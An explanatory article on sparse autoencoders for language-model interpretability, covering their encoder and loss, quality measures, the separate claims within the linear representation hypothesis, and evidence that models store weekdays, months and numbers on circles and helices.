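# Sparse autoencoders and the linearity assumption: what a dictionary of directions may miss

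## How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state of the larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long list it learned in training. Researchers hope that each direction on the list stands for something a person can name, such as French text or a closing bracket, so that the sum describes what the larger network represents at that moment. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field in which researchers try to explain how neural networks produce their outputs by analyzing their internals.

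### Activations and neurons

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies small open models, including Pythia-70M, in which an activation consists of 512 numbers and can be pictured as a point in 512-dimensional space. Researchers often take activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They can also take them from inside a layer, for instance from its MLP, a block that multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate and multiplies by a second matrix. The coordinates in the middle of an MLP are its neurons.

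We can inspect all these numbers and look for the texts on which each neuron has a high value. This sometimes shows what a neuron represents, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they have high values on unrelated texts. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In a classic vision model, one neuron responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. We learn very little about the input if we know only that such a neuron is active.

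### Superposition

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. A feature here is a variable that the network itself represents, such as whether the text is in French. An n-dimensional space has room for at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but if the directions can be slightly off perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with n.

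In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present on most inputs, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When the features were absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

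Rarity matters because overlapping directions interfere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose only the first feature is present, with strength t. The dot product of the activation with the first direction is then t, and with each of the other two it is −t/2. Replacing the negative values with zero recovers the strengths of all three features exactly, even though the activation has only two dimensions. But if all three features are present with equal strength, they cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no features.

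An even smaller example from the same survey shows how much error the interference causes. Two features share a single dimension, one stored as +1 and the other as −1, and each is present independently with probability p. A readout that sets negative numbers to zero fails only when both are present, which leaves p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance unexplained, or about 1% at p = 0.01. The best linear readout leaves half of it unexplained, however rare the features are. Reading features out of this code therefore takes a nonlinear step, which works well only if few features are present at a time.

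Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they look, because the choice of axes alone can produce them. If two features at right angles are rotated 45 degrees away from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones. Superposition in large language models remains a well-motivated hypothesis, and an autoencoder that finds interpretable directions does not by itself confirm it.

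### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Suppose, though, that activations are sparse sums of feature directions (the linear representation hypothesis). One can then try to find the directions from data alone, by searching for a set of vectors that rebuild every activation with only a few of them in use at a time. A sparse autoencoder carries out this search by gradient descent on a very large sample of activations, and nobody has to say in advance which features to look for. In the notation of Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, with z for the latents and x̂ for the reconstruction, it consists of two lines:

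z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The upper line is the encoder. It subtracts a constant vector b_dec from the activation x, then computes one number for each latent, or unit of the autoencoder. That number is the dot product of the centred activation with the latent's row of W_enc, plus an offset from b_enc. The function σ then sets most of the numbers to zero, leaving z as a long vector with a few positive entries. The lower line is the decoder. It multiplies each entry of z by that latent's column of W_dec, adds up the results and adds b_dec back. Each column is an atom, and the atoms together are the dictionary. Designers give the dictionary many more atoms than the activation has dimensions because, under superposition, there would be more features than dimensions.

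Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second, S(z), is a penalty that grows with the number of active latents or with their magnitude, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. The two terms trade off because, with a dictionary of a given size, fewer active latents generally mean a larger error.

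Three choices of σ are common. ReLU, the earliest used in work on language models, replaces negative numbers with zero. Its usual penalty is the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' values, because a count of active latents provides no useful gradient for training. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and zeroes the rest, which fixes the number of active latents, so it needs no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to GPT-4. JumpReLU has a learned threshold for each latent, zeroes values below it and leaves values above it unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trained it with the count of active latents as the penalty, using an approximate gradient for the thresholds.

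The word "latent" is deliberately more cautious than "feature". One latent that Cunningham and colleagues examined is active mostly on apostrophes. When they removed its contribution from the activation, the prediction of a following "s", as in "let's", fell the most. But the latent is inactive on some apostrophes, and the same dictionary has other latents for those in "I'll" and "don't". The network may distinguish these cases itself, or the autoencoder may have split a single apostrophe feature into several latents, and we can't tell which from a list of what activates each latent.

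### One activation by hand

Suppose an activation has two numbers, x = (3, 1), and the dictionary has two atoms, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the encoder uses the same two directions and all offsets are zero, the inputs to σ are 3 and 1. Under ReLU both latents are active, z = (3, 1), and the decoder returns 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = (3, 1), so the error is zero.

TopK with k = 1 allows only one active latent. It keeps the larger value, so the reconstruction is x̂ = (3, 0) and the error is (0, 1). The squared length of the error is 1 and that of x is 3² + 1² = 10, so the reconstruction loses a tenth of the squared length. JumpReLU with both thresholds at 2 gives the same result.

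An L1 penalty does worse here. With λ = 2, the first latent's share of the loss is (3 − z₁)² + 2z₁, which is smallest at z₁ = 2. The second latent's share is (1 − z₂)² + 2z₂, which is smallest at z₂ = 0. The reconstruction is therefore (2, 0). One latent is again active, but the squared error has doubled to 2 because the penalty has reduced the value of a latent that should be active. This effect is called shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues addressed it in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by separating the choice of which latents are active from the estimate of how strongly they activate, and applying the penalty only to the choice. TopK and JumpReLU avoid shrinkage because neither penalises the size of an active latent.

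Suppose we add a third atom of length one that points along x, at roughly (0.95, 0.32). The encoder's number for it is √10, about 3.16, which is more than 3, so TopK with k = 1 selects the new latent and rebuilds x perfectly. Larger dictionaries can reduce error at a fixed sparsity in the same way. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the limit, a dictionary with an atom for every possible activation would need only one latent each time and make no error, but would have no interesting structure. The error also can't show whether the network stored one feature along x or two along the axes, because both accounts rebuild x exactly. Only the preference for fewer active latents favours the first.

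### Three measures of quality

L0 is the average number of latents active per activation. In the example, it is 2 with both latents in use and 1 with TopK. In practice, it is often in the tens or low hundreds. For example, one autoencoder that Engels and colleagues studied has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60.

The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, is the average squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. It is 0 for a perfect autoencoder and 1 for one that always returns the average activation. If the activations in the example average to the origin, (3, 1) under TopK adds 1 to the numerator and 10 to the denominator.

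FVU treats all variance alike, and a direction with little variance may still matter a great deal to what the model does next. The remaining measure, cross-entropy recovered, looks at behaviour instead. Cross-entropy is the model's prediction loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the token that actually follows. One measures it with the model intact (CE_x), again with x̂ in place of every x (CE_x̂), and a last time with zeros in place of x (CE_0). Then

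cross-entropy recovered = (CE_0 − CE_x̂) / (CE_0 − CE_x)

A score of 100% means the model predicts as well from the reconstructions as from the real activations, and 0% means it predicts no better than if the activations were removed.

This score is hard to compare across a model because its denominator, the loss added by zeroing the activation, varies widely from one part to another. In their paper on gated autoencoders, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that Gemma-7B, an open Google model, has a loss of 2.54 when intact. Zeroing the residual stream after layer 20 raises the loss to 19.59, while zeroing the output of that layer's MLP raises it only to 2.69. An autoencoder that added 0.1 to the loss would therefore score 99.4% at the residual stream but 31% at the MLP output. High scores are thus easy to get on the residual stream. The 16-million-latent autoencoder that Gao and colleagues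 trained on GPT-4 recovers 98.2% by this measure, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicts text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Raw increases in loss are easier to compare between parts of a model.

### Where the method came from

In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the primary visual cortex might use sparse coding with an overcomplete dictionary, one with more atoms than dimensions. Machine-learning researchers later trained sparse autoencoders on images and obtained latents for things like edges, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on uses of the method. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a language model's residual stream. Wide interest dates from the autumn of 2023, when Cunningham's group and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues published their work within weeks of each other. *Towards Monosemanticity*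 (2023), the paper by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a one-layer transformer. It produced more than 4,000 latents from a layer of 512 neurons, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper.

Dictionaries have grown by a factor of thousands since then, but the decoder has mostly kept the same form, a sum of fixed atoms, each multiplied by a single number. Such an autoencoder produces a reconstruction and can be scored on L0, FVU and recovery whether or not the network stores its features that way. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. This raises the question of what a dictionary of directions contains if the features are not directions that add.

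## The separate claims inside the linearity assumption

Researchers usually state the linear representation hypothesis as a single claim, that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. This combines several claims, and some could be true of a network while others are false. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses. In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says they wanted to know whether the hypothesis is true, but soon gave that up to work out what it means, because the literature uses the term in at least three senses.

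For a sparse autoencoder, five claims matter. We can read most of them off the equation that the decoder imitates:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_m v_m

Here x is the activation, m is the number of features, v_i is a fixed direction for feature i, and f_i is a single number that is zero on most inputs.

### Five claims

The plus signs express the claim that contributions add. If they do, French text contributes the same vector to the activation whether or not it is also a legal contract. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis as a sum of one vector for each concept present. Addition would fail if French and legal text together produced an extra term that neither produces alone. A sum also ignores order. The vectors for "dog", "bites" and "man" have the same total whichever of the two does the biting, so a network that adds its features needs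 another way to record who bit whom, such as a separate feature for a dog that bites. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) examines how such mechanisms might affect the search for interpretable features.

Each f_i is a single number, so each feature varies along one line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) drops this claim but still assumes that features add. It replaces v_i with a matrix and f_i with a short list of numbers, so a feature can occupy a plane or a slightly larger space. A network might store the time of day like the position of a clock hand, which takes two coordinates. We could write any two one-dimensional features as a pair, so the paper counts a two-dimensional feature as genuine only if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active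 together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test because they are independent, and dog breeds because a dog has only one breed.

Writing a feature's contribution as f_i v_i assumes that distance along the direction measures strength. If one text is twice as angry as another, its activation should move twice as far along the anger direction. A network could violate this even on a single line, for example if a short vector along v meant "cat" and a long one meant "dog". The length would then identify the animal rather than measure how strongly it was present. The clock hand can satisfy the assumption even though it is two-dimensional, because its angle can give the hour and its length the strength.

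The equation describes how features combine into an activation, but the encoder has to recover them, which it does by comparing a dot product with a threshold. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, which is the equation above, from linear accessibility, which requires that a dot product with some fixed probe vector return f_i with little error. The probe's direction can differ from the feature's. Suppose "cat" contributes along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), and a text has cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3. The activation is 2·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1) = (5, 3). The probe (1, −1) returns 5 − 3 = 2 for cat, and the probe (0, 1) returns 3 for happy. Both values are exact, even though the features' directions are only 45 degrees apart, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

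With many features, accessibility can require many more dimensions than representation. Suppose at most k of the m features are active at a time. If any decoding procedure is allowed, every feature can be recovered exactly from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues proved that linear decoding needs on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions, and that k² log m is enough. Ignoring the logarithms, doubling the number of active features doubles the dimensions needed for unrestricted decoding and quadruples those needed for linear decoding. The lower bound also applies when a probe only has to classify each feature as active or inactive using a threshold. So an activation can be an exact sparse sum of directions even though thresholded projections misclassify some of the features. The bound is for the worst case, where the decoder must work for every combination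 of k active features. A threshold may do far better on typical inputs, as it did with the two opposite features that shared one dimension.

The last claim concerns how much of the network the equation covers. Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team but writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes two versions in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). In the weak version, the network stores some or many of its features as directions, while in the strong version it stores all or the vast majority of them this way.

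### Linear without being one-dimensional

Elhage and colleagues defined a linear representation as one in which features correspond to directions. Chris Olah, a co-author, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He uses "linear" only for the second claim, which means that features combine by addition and that a feature becomes more intense by scaling.

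The clock hand satisfies both. With u and w as two perpendicular directions, its contribution to the activation is

r(cos θ · u + sin θ · w)

where θ gives the hour and r the strength. We can add this to the contributions of other features. Increasing r moves the point outward along a ray from the origin, and changing the hour turns it about the origin. As r falls to zero, the whole circle shrinks to a point. Olah's definition therefore admits curved features but restricts their shape, because every point on the curve must lie on a ray that keeps its meaning at every strength (apart from a constant offset, which he allows).

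He gives a practical reason for putting the boundary here. If multidimensional features exist, most work in mechanistic interpretability can adapt with little change. If features don't add and scale, researchers would have to revisit basic questions, such as how to think about a network's weights. Existing evidence also still applies if features are multidimensional. Someone who probes for a property chosen in advance, such as "three o'clock", still finds a direction for it, which is one ray of the clock. But no ray is more fundamental than the others, so counting each ray as a feature would give infinitely many features, and a dictionary with a finite list of atoms can include only some of them.

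It can be unclear whether a representation is one multidimensional feature or several one-dimensional features that occur together. Olah suggests looking for continuity. If the network represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a single continuous feature. He also warns that a curve may bend through more dimensions than its basic shape requires, because neighbouring points are nearly parallel and the network may need to distinguish them more sharply than a plain circle would allow. Small components that look like noise around a circle could then be part of the representation.

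Not everyone uses "linear" as Olah does. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) model an activation as a sum of points, each from a low-dimensional shape, or manifold, which may be curved. If every manifold is a ray, their model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis, and they describe circles and other curves as outside that hypothesis. Engels and colleagues call their features linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, but nonlinear in that the subspace has more than one dimension. All of them accept that the contributions of different features add. Two authors may therefore agree entirely about a network even if one reports a circle as a counterexample to linearity and the other reports it as compatible.

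### The evidence for linearity

There is extensive evidence that networks store many features as directions. It began with word embeddings, vectors that simple models learn for individual words, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". In 2016, Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers, called linear probes, on the activations of vision models and found that the probes could identify the contents of an image more easily at deeper layers. Later researchers used probes on language models and other sequence models to read the sentiment of a text, the truth of a statement, the position of pieces on an Othello board, and the longitude of a place. In a study described in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early in a model's training.

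In steering experiments, researchers add a vector to the activation and observe a change in the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses a request. A successful experiment shows that the direction affects the output, whereas a probe could pick up information that the network never uses. Steering also gives some support to addition and scaling, since the added vector has a similar effect in many different contexts and a larger multiple usually has a larger effect. However, in the discussion of Smith's essay on LessWrong, a researcher who had evaluated steering vectors at scale reported that many concepts did not steer well, and took this as weak evidence that the model does not represent them linearly.

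There are also reasons to expect linear storage. A neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so, as Elhage and colleagues argued, a neuron in the next layer can select a linearly stored feature in one step. According to *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), Park, Choe and Veitch connected the hypothesis to three notions of linearity that had developed separately: differences between embeddings, linear probes and steering vectors. Jiang and colleagues argue that training produces linear representations partly because of the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to settle on certain solutions when many would fit the data. Their analysis assumes that the variables underlying language are binary, each either present or absent. That suits a concept such as "is in French", but it gives little guidance on how a network would store a concept with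 a continuous range of values. *Beyond the Black Box* also describes an "all-or-none" theorem that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in every model with the same output distribution or in none.

The success of sparse autoencoders is harder to count as evidence. They explain most of the variance in activations with few active latents, which seems to suggest that the activations are sparse sums. A researcher who posts as StefanHex examined this inference in an informal weekend experiment comparing sparse autoencoders with clustering, and judged the result to be evidence neither for nor against sparse autoencoders.

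In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg published a more demanding test, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, which assumes a strict form of the hypothesis and derives predictions from it. They postulate that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K atoms with positive strengths, and that the atoms are spread out enough for the strengths to be recoverable. If the features also occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many atoms on some inputs. They then prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the atoms should still contain the most common ones, given a suitable number of active latents. A larger dictionary should keep these and add rarer ones. This contradicts a common view that sparse autoencoder latents are unstable and split into narrower latents as the dictionary grows.

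The team trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They counted two atoms as matching if the cosine between them was at least 0.7. In the 4,096-atom dictionaries, 72.6% of atoms for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different datasets shared between 26% and 59% of their atoms. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the median overlap was 1% and the maximum 15%. In one case, latents tracked the prefix "a" less well as the dictionary grew and latents for the narrower prefixes "ab", "ap" and "as" took over, but they tracked it well again in the largest dictionaries. This dip vanished when the team allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, so the splitting may have come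 mainly from too strict a limit on L0.

These results support the idea that the network itself supplies the directions, but they don't establish the strong version of it. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is far closer than chance in thousands of dimensions but well short of identical. Nearly a third of the atoms lacked a match in at least one larger dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues point out that manifolds would naturally produce such instability, because different sets of atoms can cover the same curve equally well. Peng and colleagues worked with embedding models, so it remains open whether activations in text-generating models behave the same way.

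### From many features to all of them

Finding many features that are directions is little evidence that all of them are. Smith regards the weak version as well supported and the strong version as probably false. He thinks the difference matters because some AI safety plans, such as the proposal to check whether each of a model's features is safe, rely on the strong version. A complete list of directions would serve that purpose only if the network represented everything relevant as directions.

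The plan also assumes that people can understand each direction by itself. Smith calls this monosemanticity and treats it as a separate matter. A network might use a direction as a counter in some internal procedure, like the variable that counts passes through a loop in a computer program. Such a direction would satisfy every claim about linear storage, but a list of the texts that activate it might look meaningless, because the counter has a role in the procedure and corresponds to nothing in the text.

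Smith's main argument against the strong version is that a network can have knowledge without storing it anywhere in particular. Olah noted that a dictionary with 13 million latents contained latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while the knowledge of the model, Claude, extended to small coffee shops and street intersections there. He inferred that at least a hundred times as many features were still to be found. Smith replies that this follows only if a network must dedicate a direction to each piece of its knowledge. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he calls the alternative tacit representation. For example, a chess program may move its knights correctly because many circuits and rules of thumb together produce legal moves, with no internal variable for the rule. The example shows that a network could work this way, but whether language models do so on a large scale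 is an empirical question.

A reader of the essay objected that current methods can't show whether the strong hypothesis is false or is true but involves features people can't understand. Smith answered that a structure would count against the hypothesis if it had a clear function in the network but didn't fit the model of independent one-dimensional features. He cited the work of Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and compute with it. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that he should have said outright that the hypothesis "is wrong". He still considers sparse autoencoders useful for exploration, as an approximation rather than a way to find the network's true variables.

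### Stored linearly, computed nonlinearly

None of the five claims requires the network's computations to be linear. For example, the negations in a sentence such as "it is not true that she did not come" cancel if there is an even number of them. No single threshold on a weighted sum of the negations gives the right answer for every sentence, but an MLP can compute it and write it along one direction, with a positive value if the negations cancel and zero otherwise. This feature is computed nonlinearly but stored linearly, so a sparse autoencoder could find it with an ordinary latent.

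Storage is nonlinear when the activation contains the information but no projection of it gives the answer. In the same example, storage would be nonlinear before the MLP computes the answer, if the activation held each negation along its own direction. A powerful nonlinear probe could extract the answer there, but the probe might be doing the computation itself. Jake Mendel, in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), warns that such a probe can easily find structure in the data that the model cannot use.

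The distinction also limits what we learn from finding a latent. Suppose a latent is active on Arabic text. Smith points out that the network may have produced this feature by recognising the Arabic alphabet alone, or by a method that is also sensitive to grammar. The atom looks the same either way, so finding it doesn't explain how the network recognises Arabic.

### Where the atoms lie

Mendel, writing at Apollo Research, argues that a dictionary can leave something unexplained even if it reconstructs every activation perfectly. He proposes testing whether you understand an activation space by explaining it to someone else, in terms you both understand, and seeing whether they can build one that works equally well. An explanation based on superposition would list the features, describe when each is active, and tell the other person to add up their vectors. The vectors could point anywhere,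 as long as they were nearly perpendicular or, at most, reflected the correlations between features.

According to Mendel, the copy would be missing something the network uses. The vectors for the days of the week lie on a circle in the correct order, and the builder couldn't infer that arrangement from the list of features. He adds that two-dimensional maps that place similar dictionary atoms near each other show elaborate structure, although they should look random if the list had captured everything. We could give the builder the decoder matrix, which records where every atom points, but a matrix with millions of entries explains no more than the network's own weights would.

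Mendel doubts that this structure is an occasional exception to superposition. He imagines a space in which the distance between two sentences measures how much they differ in meaning. A sentence about a blue boat would lie near other sentences about blue things and near others about boats. A method that looks for clusters would find "blue" and "boats" and would appear to have discovered the units of the space, although the clusters exist only because the space is organised by meaning. Sparse autoencoders might succeed for a similar reason. Peng and colleagues partly answer this concern. In their results, the groups found by ordinary clustering only became narrower as the number of groups grew, while larger dictionaries kept about as many broad latents as smaller ones. This makes it less likely that dictionary learning is just clustering, but it doesn't explain why the atoms lie where they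 do.

### What it means for a dictionary to miss something

A dictionary of directions can reconstruct every point on a circle, even though a circle is not a direction. A large dictionary normally has atoms pointing every way in the space, so it can reconstruct any activation if enough of them are active. For a circle in the plane, four atoms pointing along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are enough to reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active at a time.

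The limit on L0 changes this. If only one atom may be active, a point halfway between two of the four atoms is 45 degrees from the nearest, and the best reconstruction loses half of the point's squared length. With twelve evenly spaced atoms, no point is more than 15 degrees from an atom, and the loss is at most about 7%. A curved feature therefore reduces reconstruction accuracy when L0 and dictionary size are both fixed.

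A dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately and still be hard to interpret. Bhalla and colleagues observe that latents that reconstruct activations well must preserve their geometry, but may not organise it in a useful and interpretable way. In an example from Smith that involves no curves, a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A dictionary with enough atoms could instead learn one for each of the nine combinations, such as "red circle" or "blue square". It would reconstruct each activation with one active latent instead of two, and so score better on L0, but a reader would have to work out from the nine latents that colour and shape vary separately. Similarly, each of the twelve atoms on the circle is active on a narrow range of points, and a reader would have to compare their directions to learn that they form a circle.

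## Concepts that lie on circles, curves or layers of magnitude

The best-known exceptions to "one concept, one direction" are the days of the week. Engels and colleagues searched for features that need at least two dimensions, and found that weekdays and months lie on circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two open language models. They also gave evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions about the calendar. Two papers from 2026 narrow this claim. One traces how a Llama model does calendar arithmetic, and the other, *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), examines whether the space between neighbouring days means anything.

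### What makes a feature irreducible

Engels and colleagues state their test for a genuine two-dimensional feature in terms of probability. Suppose each value is a point, and some rotation and shift of the axes gives it coordinates a and b. The feature is reducible if any choice of axes gives the coordinates a probability distribution p of one of these forms:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

p(a, b) = w q(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) r(a, b)

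The upper equation means that a and b are independent. In the lower one, δ(b) puts all its probability at b = 0, so a fraction w of the points lie on a single line and the remaining points, with distribution r, lie off it. The line is a one-dimensional feature that is never active at the same time as the rest.

A feature that fits neither form on any axes is irreducible. Points spread evenly around a circle are an example. Their coordinates depend on each other, since b must be near zero whenever a is at its largest, and no line meets the circle in more than two points.

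Real activations are too noisy to fit either form exactly, so the paper uses two scores. The separability index is the mutual information between a and b (how much knowing one coordinate helps predict the other), measured on the axes that make it smallest. The mixture index is the largest share of points that can fit inside a thin band around a single line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

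If the weekdays are seven isolated points on a circle, a line can pass through Monday's point and miss the other six. This fits the lower equation, with w equal to Monday's share of the points. Strictly speaking, then, the weekdays are irreducible only if activations also fill the arcs between the points. *Spokes, Not a Ring* mainly examines whether they do.

### Finding circles in a dictionary

Checking every plane in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions is impossible, so Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to narrow the search. They reasoned that a dictionary would probably cover a circle with many atoms pointing in similar directions, so they grouped atoms by cosine similarity. For each group, they rebuilt the activations from that group's latents alone and plotted the result along its directions of greatest variance.

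In GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 atoms from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half by hand. Three groups contained circles, one each for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. All three ranked in the top 28 when they ordered the groups by the two scores. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 groups from layer 8 and again found circles for the days of the week and the months. On these circles, "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

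The full shape of these groups is closer to a cone than a circle, because the direction of greatest variance acts as an intensity that sets the circle's radius. A cone is still linear by Chris Olah's definition.

The search found very few circles for the number of groups inspected. Other multidimensional features may be rare, may need more than two dimensions, may have been missed by the clustering, or may have been among the inspected groups but hard to interpret. The result therefore shows that such features exist in language models, but gives little evidence of how common they are.

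### Two days after Saturday

A network that represents the days of the week on a circle could do calendar arithmetic by rotation. If the days are numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, day n sits at an angle of n × 360°/7. To find the day two days after Saturday, the network would start at Saturday's angle of 257.1° (day 5) and rotate by 102.9°. This gives 360°, which is the same angle as 0°, so the answer is Monday. Rotation wraps around at the end of the week, whereas ordinary addition gives 5 + 2 = 7 and needs a further step to convert 7 to 0.

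An activation would hold the cosine and sine of each angle rather than the angle itself, so the network would have to multiply:

cos(s + t) = cos s · cos t − sin s · sin t

sin(s + t) = sin s · cos t + cos s · sin t

Saturday is the point (−0.22, −0.97) and a two-day turn is (−0.22, 0.97). The angle-addition formulas give a cosine of 0.05 + 0.95 = 1 and a sine of 0.22 − 0.22 = 0 (with the products rounded), so the result is (1, 0), Monday's point. Researchers had already found a similar algorithm, which they called the "clock", in small networks trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around.

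To see whether large models use their circles, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every weekday and every interval from one to seven days, and 144 similar prompts for months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give, so finding a circle in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model can calculate with it.

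The interventions provide the causal evidence. The team fitted a linear probe that maps the activation at the token naming the starting day to a point on a circle. They then moved this point to another day's position and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over the prompts. If the circle holds all the information about the day that the model needs for its answer, the answer should change to match the new day.

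In the early layers, this had almost as large an effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect dropped around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy information about the day to the last token. In Mistral 7B, the team also placed the activation at points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggested that the model uses the angle to identify the day.

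At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the plane found by clustering the autoencoder's atoms worked nearly as well as a probe fitted to the prompts with labels. The measure is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative number favours the new answer. The difference was −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with the probe. When the team applied both at layer 6 without refitting them, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.32 and the probe gave 0.03, so in this case the autoencoder's plane transferred better to the other layer.

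These experiments show that the models read the starting day from a circle, but not that they add days by rotating around it. Adding seven days should be the easiest case for a model that rotates, because a full turn returns every point to where it started, yet Mistral 7B got all seven of those prompts wrong.

### Adding in base ten

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced the calculation itself in Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of one of the models above. They looked for small subspaces that each hold a single variable, such as the starting month. If a subspace holds the starting month, copying its contents from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December.

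At the last token, these swaps worked almost every time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, swaps of the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, while swaps of the answer began to work. So this MLP combines the month with the interval. If it did so by rotating around a circle of months, that circle should be present at the last token near layer 18. The team found a circle at the earlier token that names the month, but did not reliably find one at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

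At layer 18, they found an ordinary sum. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month that 14 wraps around to. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, tended to produce 14. On a circle of twelve months, 3 and 15 are the same point, March, but in these experiments 3 and 15 led the model to output different numbers, so the activation must still have distinguished them.

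The model converts the sum to a month in later layers, and it most often fails at this step. With intervals of up to 24 months, Llama-3.1-8B answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% when it was larger. Even when the model gave the wrong month, copying its activation into an addition prompt recovered the correct sum in 63% of attempts. On a circle, January follows December just as April follows March, so a model that added by moving around the circle would have no obvious reason to fail when the sum exceeds 12.

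Circles still play a part in the sum, but their periods come from the number system rather than the calendar. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that language models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that winds around an axis while moving along it. On a helix with a period of ten, 4 and 14 share an angle but lie at different distances along the axis. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on the addition task and recovered circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, in line with this and other earlier work. The number 14 is four tenths of the way around the circle of period 10, four fifths of the way around the circle of period 5, and at the start of the circle of period 2. Circles with short periods separate neighbouring numbers sharply, and those with long periods separate numbers that are far apart.

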